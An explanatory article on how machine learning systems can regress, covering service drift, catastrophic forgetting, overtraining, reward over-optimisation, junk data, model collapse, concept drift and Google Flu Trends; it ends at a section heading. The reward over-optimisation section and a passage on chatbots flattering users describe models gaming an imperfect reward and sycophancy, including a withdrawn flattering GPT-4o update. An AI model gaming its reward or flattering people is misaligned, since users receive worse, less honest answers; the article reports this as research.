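# Can machine learning systems get worse, and what drives their progress besides faster hardware?

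## What it means for an AI system to improve, stall or get worse

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs acquire their abilities from data rather than from hand-written rules. These programs have improved so fast in the 2020s that many people who build or sell them assume they can only get better. A common saying is that today's AI is the worst anyone will ever use. Whether that is true depends on what "AI" refers to and where the improvement has come from.

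Prospect's *Chatbots may not get better. Look at how search engines got worse* (2025), an essay against the idea, credits the saying to Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI at work. In his 2024 book, excerpted in Lynch Insights' *Co-Intelligence*, Mollick predicted that whatever AI a reader has now is "going to be the worst AI you will ever use". Stanford Seed (2024) recorded a softer version in an interview, as the last of his four rules for working with AI: "Assume this is the worst AI you will ever use." That is sound advice for the startups he complained about in the interview, which build around the limits of current models. An assumption can be useful for planning even if it sometimes fails, whereas one clear counterexample is enough to disprove a prediction.

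Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, predicted that models would keep improving. In Stanford eCorner's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?* (2024), he told students that GPT-4 was "the dumbest model any of you will ever, ever have to use again". Maginative reported that he added on the same visit that "we are not near the top of this curve". A year later, Lenny's Newsletter described a product strategy based on the same expectation. Introducing an interview with Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, it described a policy of building for abilities that are only just emerging, since present models are "the worst you'll ever use for the rest of your life".

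Rock forecasts the reverse in *Are LLMs the Best That They Will Ever Be?*, arguing that large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, may never be better for their users than they are now. The companies that run them lose money, and Rock expects the pressure to make a profit to lead them to fill the chatbots' answers with advertising, as happened with web search. Rock grants that the technology may keep improving, so this forecast about products and Altman's about models could both be right.

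### How developers make a model

Nearly all the systems in question are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and developers train the network by adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). Training produces a file of these numbers, which determine how the model responds.

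In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text or other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. All later training is called post-training. Developers fine-tune the base model on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which makes some outputs more common by rewarding them and penalising others.

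The usual yardstick for pretraining is the loss, or log-perplexity. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average negative natural log of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens predicted, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and the model gives "really" a probability of 0.5, then "like" 0.8, then "chocolate" 0.25. The negative logs are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, which add up to 2.30.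 Dividing by the three tokens gives a loss of 0.77. If more training raised the probability of "chocolate" to 0.5, the loss would fall to 0.54.

Someone who wants a bug fixed has no direct interest in that number. Raschka stresses that it measures prediction, not success at tasks, although it has tracked perceived usefulness surprisingly well in OpenAI's record of its base models, published in November 2026. To measure success at tasks, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule.

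Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, and inference compute is the number the finished model uses to answer. Since about 2024, developers have trained models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes much more inference compute and often gives better results. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without such reasoning answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them, and chose the coffee bean. A score therefore depends on both the model and the amount of computation it had for answering, and a company can change that amount without changing the model's weights.

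### Four things that can get worse

An AI model's weights do not wear out, and a copy is as good as the original. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, these models are static without human intervention. But people do train the weights further, which can make the model worse. Strictly speaking, this creates a new file, and the old one survives if somebody kept it.

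Most people, though, use a service that runs on such files. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Any of these parts can change while the weights stay the same, and so can the choice of which model answers. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Mollick's complaint that people who asked "GPT-5" without paying to pick the model sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, possibly within a single conversation. An essay at AI-RDN argues that chatbots may keep their raw capability while companies reserve more and more of it for people who pay a lot.

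*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which a service can change while customers are using it. Version drift is a change in how the provider delivers the same model, such as new infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. Product drift is the replacement or removal of the model behind the name. Facchini asked models from five providers to decide on investments in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the test over 13 months, with 248,400 calls in all. The first round, in September 2025, covered four models. A year later, the providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the access route that Facchini used. The fourth was still available under its old name, but its bias toward founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its former size. This is evidence of change rather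 than decline, since a smaller bias is arguably an improvement. It does suggest that customers cannot rely much on a service's name to know what they are getting.

Judging a new version means comparing it with its predecessor on the same test. Scoring lower than the predecessor, or than the system itself did earlier, is a regression. But versions have many abilities, and there is no single right way to combine them into one score. Suppose an old model scores 70 in mathematics and 70 in writing, and its successor scores 90 and 60. The average has risen from 70 to 75, but the successor is worse for everyone who used the old model for writing. OpenAI met this problem with GPT-4o. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out, then restored it because some subscribers preferred its conversational style and warmth. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, when, by its own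 count, only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day (OpenAI, 2026).

Finally, the frontier is the best performance that any system has reached by a given date. On a fixed test it cannot fall, because it is a running maximum, but it can stall, meaning that it stops rising although the effort continues. The research group Epoch AI tracks the frontier with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. GPT-5 set a record of 150.0 in August 2025, Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.1 in November, and GPT-5.4 Pro raised it to 158.6 in March 2026. GPT-5 Pro also set a record, 150.3 in October 2025, but its uncertainty range ran from 148.9 to 152.5, so it may not have been better than GPT-5.

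The public can't always use the best AI system. In his 2024 interview, Mollick argued that a bank like Goldman Sachs had nothing better than GPT-4, which was open to nearly everyone. But in August 2025 Altman told reporters, according to Fortune (2025), "We have better models, and we just can't offer them", because OpenAI lacked the computing capacity. Since the saying is about AI that people use, the best public service is more relevant to it than the record. The best public service can get worse when a company withdraws or restricts its strongest model.

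### Ability and behaviour

A model's ability is what it can do under some prompt or setting, while its behaviour is what it does by default. People who confuse the two can see a decline where there is none, as a dispute over GPT-4 shows. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that performance on some tasks had become substantially worse. GPT-4's score fell sharply on a test that involved identifying prime numbers. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was deteriorating.

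All 500 numbers in Chen and colleagues' test were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published by AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30, so that no small factor would reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always that it was composite. In most cases, neither version carried out the divisions. Because the original test contained only primes, the change in GPT-4's usual answer looked like a collapse in ability. The decline in programming had a similar cause. Chen and colleagues had checked whether the output would run exactly as it stood, not whether the code was correct, so the June version lost marks for adding text around its code.

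It is hard to prove that a model has lost an ability, because a tester who fails to bring it out might have succeeded with a better prompt. Random variation in the answers adds to the difficulty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues asked the same version of a model the same question again, they got a different answer in 2.8% of cases for one model and 7.0% for another.

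Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a change in a model's behaviour can feel much the same to users as a loss of ability, because people build their prompts and programs around what the model does by default, and either change can break them.

Their explanation of why ability should stay stable has held up less well. They attributed ability to pretraining, which is so expensive that developers never repeat it for the same model, and behaviour to fine-tuning, which is cheap and frequent. Raschka still makes roughly this division, with pretraining supplying knowledge and post-training giving the model access to it. But Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. Later training that adds abilities could presumably also remove them.

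### The no-regression argument

People who repeat the saying seldom spell out the reasoning behind it. Written out, the no-regression argument goes like this:

1. A trained model is a file, which its owner can keep and copy.
2. Developers test new versions and release only the better ones.
3. Chips, money, methods and data keep growing.

Therefore later systems are never worse than earlier ones.

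Premise 1 covers the weights, which companies do keep. When OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025, Altman promised to store its weights on "a special hard drive" for future historians, as TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* reported. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pledges to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Preservation does not keep a model available to customers, however, because the cost of offering models to the public rises roughly in line with the number offered, as the same document explains. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the exception. Facchini leaves them out of the analysis because an organisation that runs its own copy decides when it changes.

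Premise 2, which is about new versions, describes normal practice fairly well. Bengio and colleagues write that developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until a model meets its specifications. When GPT-4o replaced GPT-4, OpenAI said the newer model was better at writing, programming and science, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4 retires at the end of April*. But the premise depends on what "better" means. Bengio and colleagues warn that pre-release tests often overstate how useful a system is in practice, and companies have released updates that they soon had to withdraw. A developer may also want something its users do not. Prospect's essay cites chatbots that flatter people because people reward flattery, and Elon Musk's efforts to make his chatbot Grok's answers match his own views. The premise also leaves out changes to a running service's filters, settings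 or computing budget that happen without a new version.

Premise 3 is about the frontier, but the conclusion as worded does not need it there. If people keep the best model and its score stands, the record cannot fall even if every input stops growing. Ruling out a stall would require growth in the inputs. So would the saying, because today's AI is the worst anyone will use only if something better follows. In a February 2025 post that Tokenomic reproduces, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If that is right, and a tenfold increase in resources produces one step of improvement, two steps take a hundredfold increase and three a thousandfold, so the inputs have to keep multiplying. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom Prospect's essay cites, suspects that progress follows an S-curve and will level off. Bengio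 and colleagues think that a slowdown, a steady pace and a sharp acceleration are all plausible up to 2030.

Training compute is the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the time they run and the share of that time they spend on useful work, so faster chips raise only one of four factors. Better algorithms and better data reduce the training compute needed for a given level of performance, and the factor of that reduction is their compute-efficiency gain. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain. Post-training and inference compute add to what a model can do after pretraining. All of these inputs cost money, as do the researchers. If a company trains on ten times as many chips, with the other three factors unchanged, and uses a method that halves the compute required, its effective compute rises twentyfold without any faster hardware.

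## How further training can damage a model

Premise 1 of the no-regression argument holds for a stored copy, but not for a model that keeps learning. Because pretraining is expensive, developers usually add abilities by fine-tuning an existing model, as Marek, Cho and colleagues note in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026). Such training can erase old skills or leave a network less able to learn new ones, and a flawed target or poor data can make the model worse overall.

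### Catastrophic forgetting

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on that batch, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls how far the weights move. Many skills depend on the same weights, so training only on a new task can move those weights to values that make the model worse at an old one.

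A network with two weights can show how training on a new task damages performance on an old one. Suppose the network multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results, and both weights are 1. In the old task, the inputs 1 and 1 should give 2, and they do. In the new task, the inputs 1 and 0 should give 3. Training on the new task raises the first weight to 3 but doesn't change the second, because its input is 0 and it has no effect on the output. The old inputs now give 4 instead of 2. Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, but the training batches contained no old examples to move the second weight towards −1.

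When a model learns a new task, it can lose its ability to do earlier ones. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen called this "catastrophic interference" in 1989, and most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. The loss can be total. Marek and colleagues taught a tiny language model to add numbers, then to reverse digits, sort them and do a second kind of addition. As it learned each task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

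How much a model forgets depends on how developers train it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers that someone else wrote, whereas in reinforcement learning it learns from its own answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods in *RL's Razor*, using a Qwen model with 3 billion weights. They trained dozens of versions on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. The versions trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their earlier scores, while supervised versions that did equally well on the new task lost much more.

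Shenfeld and colleagues explain the gap by how far each method shifts the model's answers. They measure the shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a given question is

KL = Σ p₀(y) × ln(p₀(y) / p(y))

where p₀(y) and p(y) are the probabilities that the original and the retrained model give to answer y, and the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the original model gave two answers 0.5 each and the new one gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.02. At 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.51.

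Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the idea on a small network that labels handwritten digits, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. Supervised training used one arbitrarily chosen correct label, while reinforcement learning strengthened whichever correct label the network was already most likely to give. The KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, and for 71% in the language models. The distance the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well. When the researchers chose labels that kept the divergence as small as possible, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They do not know why a larger shift on the new task damages old knowledge.

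Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the forgetting blamed on supervised fine-tuning comes from developers choosing the settings that maximise the score on the new task. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, a Qwen model they taught to use tools scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on its earlier abilities. On a Llama model, well-chosen settings let supervised training match reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting. They found that careful settings also matter for self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that can see a worked example guides the model's own attempts. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) proposed this method in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. But poor settings may not explain the whole gap in *RL's Razor*, because that comparison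 already covered many settings and used the best trade-offs for each method.

Reinforcement learning causes forgetting too. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a model that handles images and text on five tasks in a row, from medical questions to financial charts. They measured its accuracy on each task just after training on it, and again at the end of the sequence. With supervised fine-tuning, average accuracy fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. With GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, it fell from 59.3% to 48.5%. With their own method, which penalises changes to the weights that changed most during earlier tasks, it fell only from 69.7% to 67.3%.

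Forgetting can happen even within a single reinforcement-learning run on a fixed set of problems. In GRPO, the model tries each problem several times, and training compares the attempts. If they all succeed, there is nothing to compare, and the problem has no influence on the update. Updates for other problems can then erode the model's ability to solve it. If every attempt eventually fails, the problem again has no influence, so the model may never recover the skill.

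In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by saving the successful answers from such runs and using them for supervised training, once in the original order and once shuffled. In a programming test with a small Llama model, training in the original order left performance an average of 12.4 points below the best level reached on each problem, compared with 4.3 points for the shuffled order. The average score still rose by about 29 points in the ordered run, so anyone watching only the average would have missed the loss.

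The most direct remedy is replay, which means mixing old examples into the new training. Developers outside the original company rarely have the pretraining data, but Marek and colleagues found that a language model can generate a substitute. Given only the marker that opens a text, a small Llama model produced passages that resembled articles, stories and computer code. The researchers then trained the model on a language for describing hardware while penalising any change in its predictions on those passages, which almost eliminated the forgetting. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for models with 7 to 8 billion weights. In its hardest test, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.93 points without replay, and by 0.65 points when the new training included the model's own answers for 10% of the old examples.

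Reloading a saved copy brings back everything the model forgot, but it also removes the new skill. A developer who wants both in one model has to train again, with replay or gentler settings.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose its ability to learn. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, gave image-recognition networks thousands of tasks of equal difficulty, one after another. Each task was to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. They tested a network only on the task it had just learned, so forgetting earlier tasks could not affect the result. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

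The same thing happened to a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Its walking improved for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed at every attempt, although its surroundings had not changed.

Part of the explanation is that a new network starts with small random weights, which make its units differ from one another. As training goes on, the weights grow, many units go silent almost permanently, and others become near-duplicates. Gradient descent can do little with a silent unit, because a small change to its weights usually has no effect on the output. The network then has fewer useful units for learning a new skill.

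Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets the units that contribute least. It estimates a unit's contribution from the strength of its output and outgoing connections. To reset a unit, the method gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the reset does not disturb what the network already does. It then protects the unit from another reset for a while, because the unit would otherwise immediately rank as least useful again. In one experiment, the method reset only about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates.

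In one test, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, five more at a time. With ordinary training it ended up 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100, and continual backpropagation removed the gap. Penalising large weights also helped in many of the tests, but several popular techniques, including the Adam optimiser, made the problem worse.

It is unclear how much of this applies to chatbots. Dohare and colleagues did not test large language models, because a single training run costs millions of dollars. In their tests the loss was greatest in small networks, and they note that it may not occur at all over only a few tasks. A chatbot typically goes through a few stages of post-training rather than thousands of unrelated tasks.

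Going back to an early saved copy restores the model's ability to learn well, but it loses everything the model has learned since. Companies usually avoid the problem by discarding the old network and training a new one on the old and new data together.

### Too much pretraining

Longer pretraining nearly always lowers the loss, and developers now train on far more than the 20 tokens per weight that researchers recommended in 2022. Llama-3-8B learned from 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining can make a model perform worse after post-training.

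Researchers tested OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights and published snapshots from different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving up to the last snapshot, at 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, that snapshot scored up to 3% lower than the one from 2.3 trillion tokens on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it was only about as good after fine-tuning as the snapshot from 1.5 trillion tokens, so the last 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining had not improved the fine-tuned model.

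Springer and colleagues attribute this to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their weights as pretraining continues. They trained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise of the same size to all their weights. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the noise raised its perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also raised perplexity more in models that had been pretrained for longer. At first the base model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so more pretraining still produces a better final model. Past a certain point, the added damage from fine-tuning outweighs the improvement in the base model, and the final model gets worse.

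Marek and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that small models run out of room for new information. A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight, so after very long pretraining, new information has to displace old. They pretrained two versions of a model with 6 million weights, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000, then trained both on Spanish with a penalty for changes in their English predictions. The version with less pretraining could improve its Spanish without losing English, while the one with more could improve in either language only by getting worse in the other.

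If capacity is the cause, larger models should tolerate more pretraining. Springer and colleagues did not see the decline in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, which is consistent with this. The decline may still appear in that model with more tokens, but the evidence for it comes mainly from small models.

A developer can undo this damage by returning to a copy of the model saved before the turning point. The base model's own scores don't show where that point is, so the developer has to fine-tune several snapshots and compare the results.

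### Over-optimised rewards

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer, and people cannot rate millions of them. Developers therefore train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is an imperfect proxy for what people want.

Errors in the reward model matter little early in training, because most answers with higher scores really are better. But a high score can come from real quality or from an error in the reward model, and training reinforces both. As the easy improvements run out, the chatbot moves towards unusual answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, and more of the gain in score comes from errors. The score (the proxy reward) then keeps rising while real quality (the true reward) falls. *Revisiting scaling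 laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term "overoptimization" only for this stage.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall. They needed far more ratings than they could collect from people, so they let a "gold-standard" reward model play the part of the human raters and trained proxy models on its judgments. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the formula

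R(d) = d × (α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained chatbot and its starting point, and α and β are constants that depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the true reward is 1.00 at d = 1 and peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7. By d = 7.4 the whole gain has gone, and beyond that the chatbot is worse than when it started.

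Training without a reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences. The same formula fitted the results, with GPT-4's verdicts used as a stand-in for true quality. Both studies used an AI judge, so the exact curve for human raters could differ. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 may be a public example of the problem.

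Developers can fully repair the damage by going back to a copy of the model saved near its peak quality. They can't use the proxy score to find that copy, because the score is still rising at that point. They need a separate measure of quality, such as fresh human ratings, to know when to stop training.

### Junk data

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a finished model is pretrained further on low-grade social-media posts. They built a junk set of short, very popular posts and a control set of long posts that nobody had liked or shared, both drawn from a million public posts on Twitter (now X). Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens. They trained four small models on one set or the other and then repeated the instruction tuning.

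Before the experiment, the Llama model, with 8 billion weights, answered 77.2% of the harder ARC questions correctly when it reasoned step by step. Training on the control posts reduced this to 72.1%, and training on the junk reduced it to 57.2%. Training on mixtures of the two gave scores in between, which were lower when the mixture contained more junk. The model also became much worse at finding information in long texts. In most of its wrong answers on ARC, it had skipped the reasoning, perhaps because it had been trained on very short posts.

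The effect depended heavily on how junk was defined. In a second version, Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort the posts by quality, regardless of popularity. Training on pure junk still lowered the ARC score, from 76.6% to 67.7%, but a model trained on a mixture with only 20% good posts did as well as the control. Companies filter their training data and mix many sources, so the experiment is better evidence of what unfiltered updates could do than of what happens to commercial models.

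Further training on clean data did not undo the harm. Xing and colleagues tried up to 50,000 instruction examples, with almost five times as many tokens as the junk, and the model's ARC score remained 17.3 points below the original's. Restoring the original weights would have fixed the problem at once. Keeping a copy is most valuable for this kind of damage, because nobody has yet shown that more training can fully repair it.

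### Model collapse

Developers train language models on web text, and much new text on the web comes from earlier models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens if this continues for many generations. They define model collapse as a process in which one generation's output pollutes the next generation's training data. Rare things disappear from the output first, and eventually the output varies little and barely resembles the original data.

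Sampling alone can start to degrade a model trained on another model's output, because rare phrases may be left out by chance. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 items on average, and a model generates 1,000 items to train its successor. The chance that the phrase never appears is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the phrase is missing and the successor learns only from those items, it cannot recover the phrase.

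The loss of variety is easiest to calculate for a normal distribution, the bell curve. Take n samples from one, fit a new curve to them, draw n samples from the new curve, and repeat. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the curve that makes the samples most probable. Its variance, a measure of spread, is then the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is too small, on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After t rounds:

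expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^t × original variance

With 100 samples per round, the expected variance falls by 1% each round, so about 37% remains after 100 rounds. With 10,000 samples per round, 99% would remain after 100 rounds.

Shumailov and colleagues prove a stronger result. The variance in any one chain of models shrinks to zero with probability 1, even when the estimate is corrected by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. As a simplified example, suppose each round multiplies the variance by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance. The average factor is 1, but one round of each leaves only 0.75 of the original variance. A few chains with enormous variance keep the average up while nearly all the others collapse.

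"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" reports a test on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. The model was fine-tuned on real articles and then continued passages from them. Each later generation was trained on continuations produced by the one before, and performance got worse over the generations. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was only minor when each generation also received a random 10% of the original data.

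That last result points to the main objection, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) raise in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They argue that generated text is added to the human-written text on the web and does not replace it. When they added each generation's output to all the earlier data, including the original, collapse no longer occurred. In the bell curve example, if each fit uses all the samples so far, the variance shrinks less each round because the newest batch is a smaller share of the total. Round k multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(nk²). With n = 100 samples per round, about 98% of the variance remains however many rounds follow, compared with 37% after 100 rounds of replacement.

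Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, apply a stricter standard. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether any of it remains. In their simple linear model, synthetic data of lower quality than the real data adds an error that disappears only if the synthetic share of the training set shrinks towards zero. The two results seem to conflict but are compatible, because an error can stay limited without disappearing. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that models trained on accumulated data avoid collapse but still do worse than models trained only on real data.

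In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in the research, some of them conflicting, and argued that public discussion had turned a complicated question into an oversimplified threat. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes most of the eight, including a sudden large fall in performance, error that grows forever, variety that shrinks to nothing, and a change in how much each additional piece of data helps. The catastrophic versions depend on replacing real data, which no developer has an obvious reason to do. Modest, lasting damage from careless use of generated text is more plausible. Well-chosen synthetic data can also improve a model.

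A 2026 theoretical study, *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, considers many models that learn from one another. Whether a model collapses depends on whether it receives data, directly or through other models, from a model with no stable source. A model trained entirely on synthetic data can avoid collapse if the model that produced that data learned only from stable sources.

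A developer can undo the collapse by reloading an older model, but training its successors will still require the original data, so the developer must have saved that data as well as the weights. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that this requirement gives an advantage to companies that collected web text before text generated by language models became widespread online.

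## Unchanged models in a changing world

A saved copy protects a model from bad training, but the model can still go out of date. It can get more answers wrong with the same weights because it faces different questions or because the right answers have changed.

### Covariate shift and concept drift

The average error of a model depends on the cases it meets:

expected error = Σ P(x) × P(y | x) × error(f(x), y)

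Here x is an input, y a possible correct answer and f(x) the model's answer. P(x) is how common the input is, P(y | x) is the probability that y is correct for that input, and the sum runs over all pairs of x and y. If the weights don't change, neither does f, so a lasting rise in the expected error must come from a change in P(x) or P(y | x).

A change in P(x) is called covariate shift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that uses social and economic data to make predictions about its customers, and whose customer base then changes. Suppose its predictions are right for 95% of older customers and 70% of younger ones. If 10% of customers are young, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%. If half are young, overall accuracy is 82.5%, even though accuracy within each group is the same.

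Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), so the same input now has a different right answer. Suppose 80 of every 100 loan applicants with a certain record repay, and a lender's model predicts that all of them will. It is right 80% of the time. After a recession only 40 in 100 repay, and the same prediction is right 40% of the time. Predicting that all of these applicants will default would now be right 60% of the time. Retraining could therefore recover 20 of the 40 lost percentage points, but not the other 20, because the outcome has become harder to predict. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle warn in *Tracking Adaptation Time* that a fall in accuracy alone does not show whether a model has failed to adapt or the data have become harder.

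Usage of the term "concept drift" varies. The 2020 review *Learning under Concept Drift* applies it to both kinds of change. Neither kind always reduces accuracy. The model in the example would become more accurate if the business attracted more older customers.

### How models age

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) studied how a model's error changes with its age, meaning the time since it was last trained. They used 32 datasets on the weather in Basel, delays at hospital clinics, flight delays at US airports and share prices. They tested four common types of model on each dataset: a linear model, two kinds built from decision trees, and a neural network. Each model learned from one year of data and then made predictions for later dates. They divided its squared error at the later date by its squared error just after training, so a ratio of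 2 means that the squared error had doubled.

Performance got worse as the models aged in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs. All the models predicted well at first, and none of the datasets contained an abrupt change in the quantity being predicted.

The models got worse in different ways. Some errors grew slowly and occasionally shrank again. Others stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. In a third group, the typical error hardly changed but the gap between good and bad cases widened, so a user who checked only the typical error would have missed the decline. Some errors also rose and fell with the seasons.

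Vela and colleagues show that some models are much more fragile than others. On one dataset, the neural network began to fail after a year of accurate predictions, while the linear model stayed accurate throughout. Their conclusion that the causes of ageing lie more in the models than in the data goes too far, because the link between inputs and outcomes can drift even if the outcomes look steady.

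### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began using people's searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Official figures took a week or two to appear, but Google could count searches almost immediately. Its developers compared 50 million common searches with official figures from 2003 to 2007 and built a model from the 45 that matched best.

*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the estimates with ten seasons of official data, using R², the share of week-to-week variation in one series that the other accounts for. The original model's R² was 0.91 over the period used to build it and 0.64 afterwards. The model almost completely missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic. Google replaced it that September, but R² for the new version also fell, from 0.94 to 0.73.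 In the winter of 2012–13, the new version estimated the peak at 10.6% of doctor visits, when the true figure was 6.1%. R² for that winter was still 0.90 because the estimates, though far too high, rose and fell with the epidemic.

Researchers disagree about the causes. Olson and colleagues suspect that people began searching differently, and that later epidemics differed from those used to build the model, for example in the ages of the patients. Google also changed its search engine. It reported in 2011 that it had begun to suggest related searches, and in 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could have produced more flu searches without more flu. Other critics blame the original method. With 50 million searches to choose from and only 1,152 official data points, some searches would match by chance, or because they also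 peaked in winter. If these critics are right, the early score overstated the model's accuracy, and part of the apparent decline was not due to ageing.

Kandula and Shaman (2019) think the service deserves a better reputation, as they explain in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*. Earlier studies had judged it against final official figures, which were not available when Google made its estimates, and the first official figures for each week also contained errors. Outside 2012–13, Google's mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of the first official figures. In 2012–13 it was more than ten times as large as in any of the three previous seasons, which looks more like a sudden shock than a gradual decline. A simple correction using recent official figures would have cut that season's error by 80%. Google revised the model in 2013 and 2014, and stopped publishing estimates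 in August 2015 without giving a reason.

### Models in hospitals

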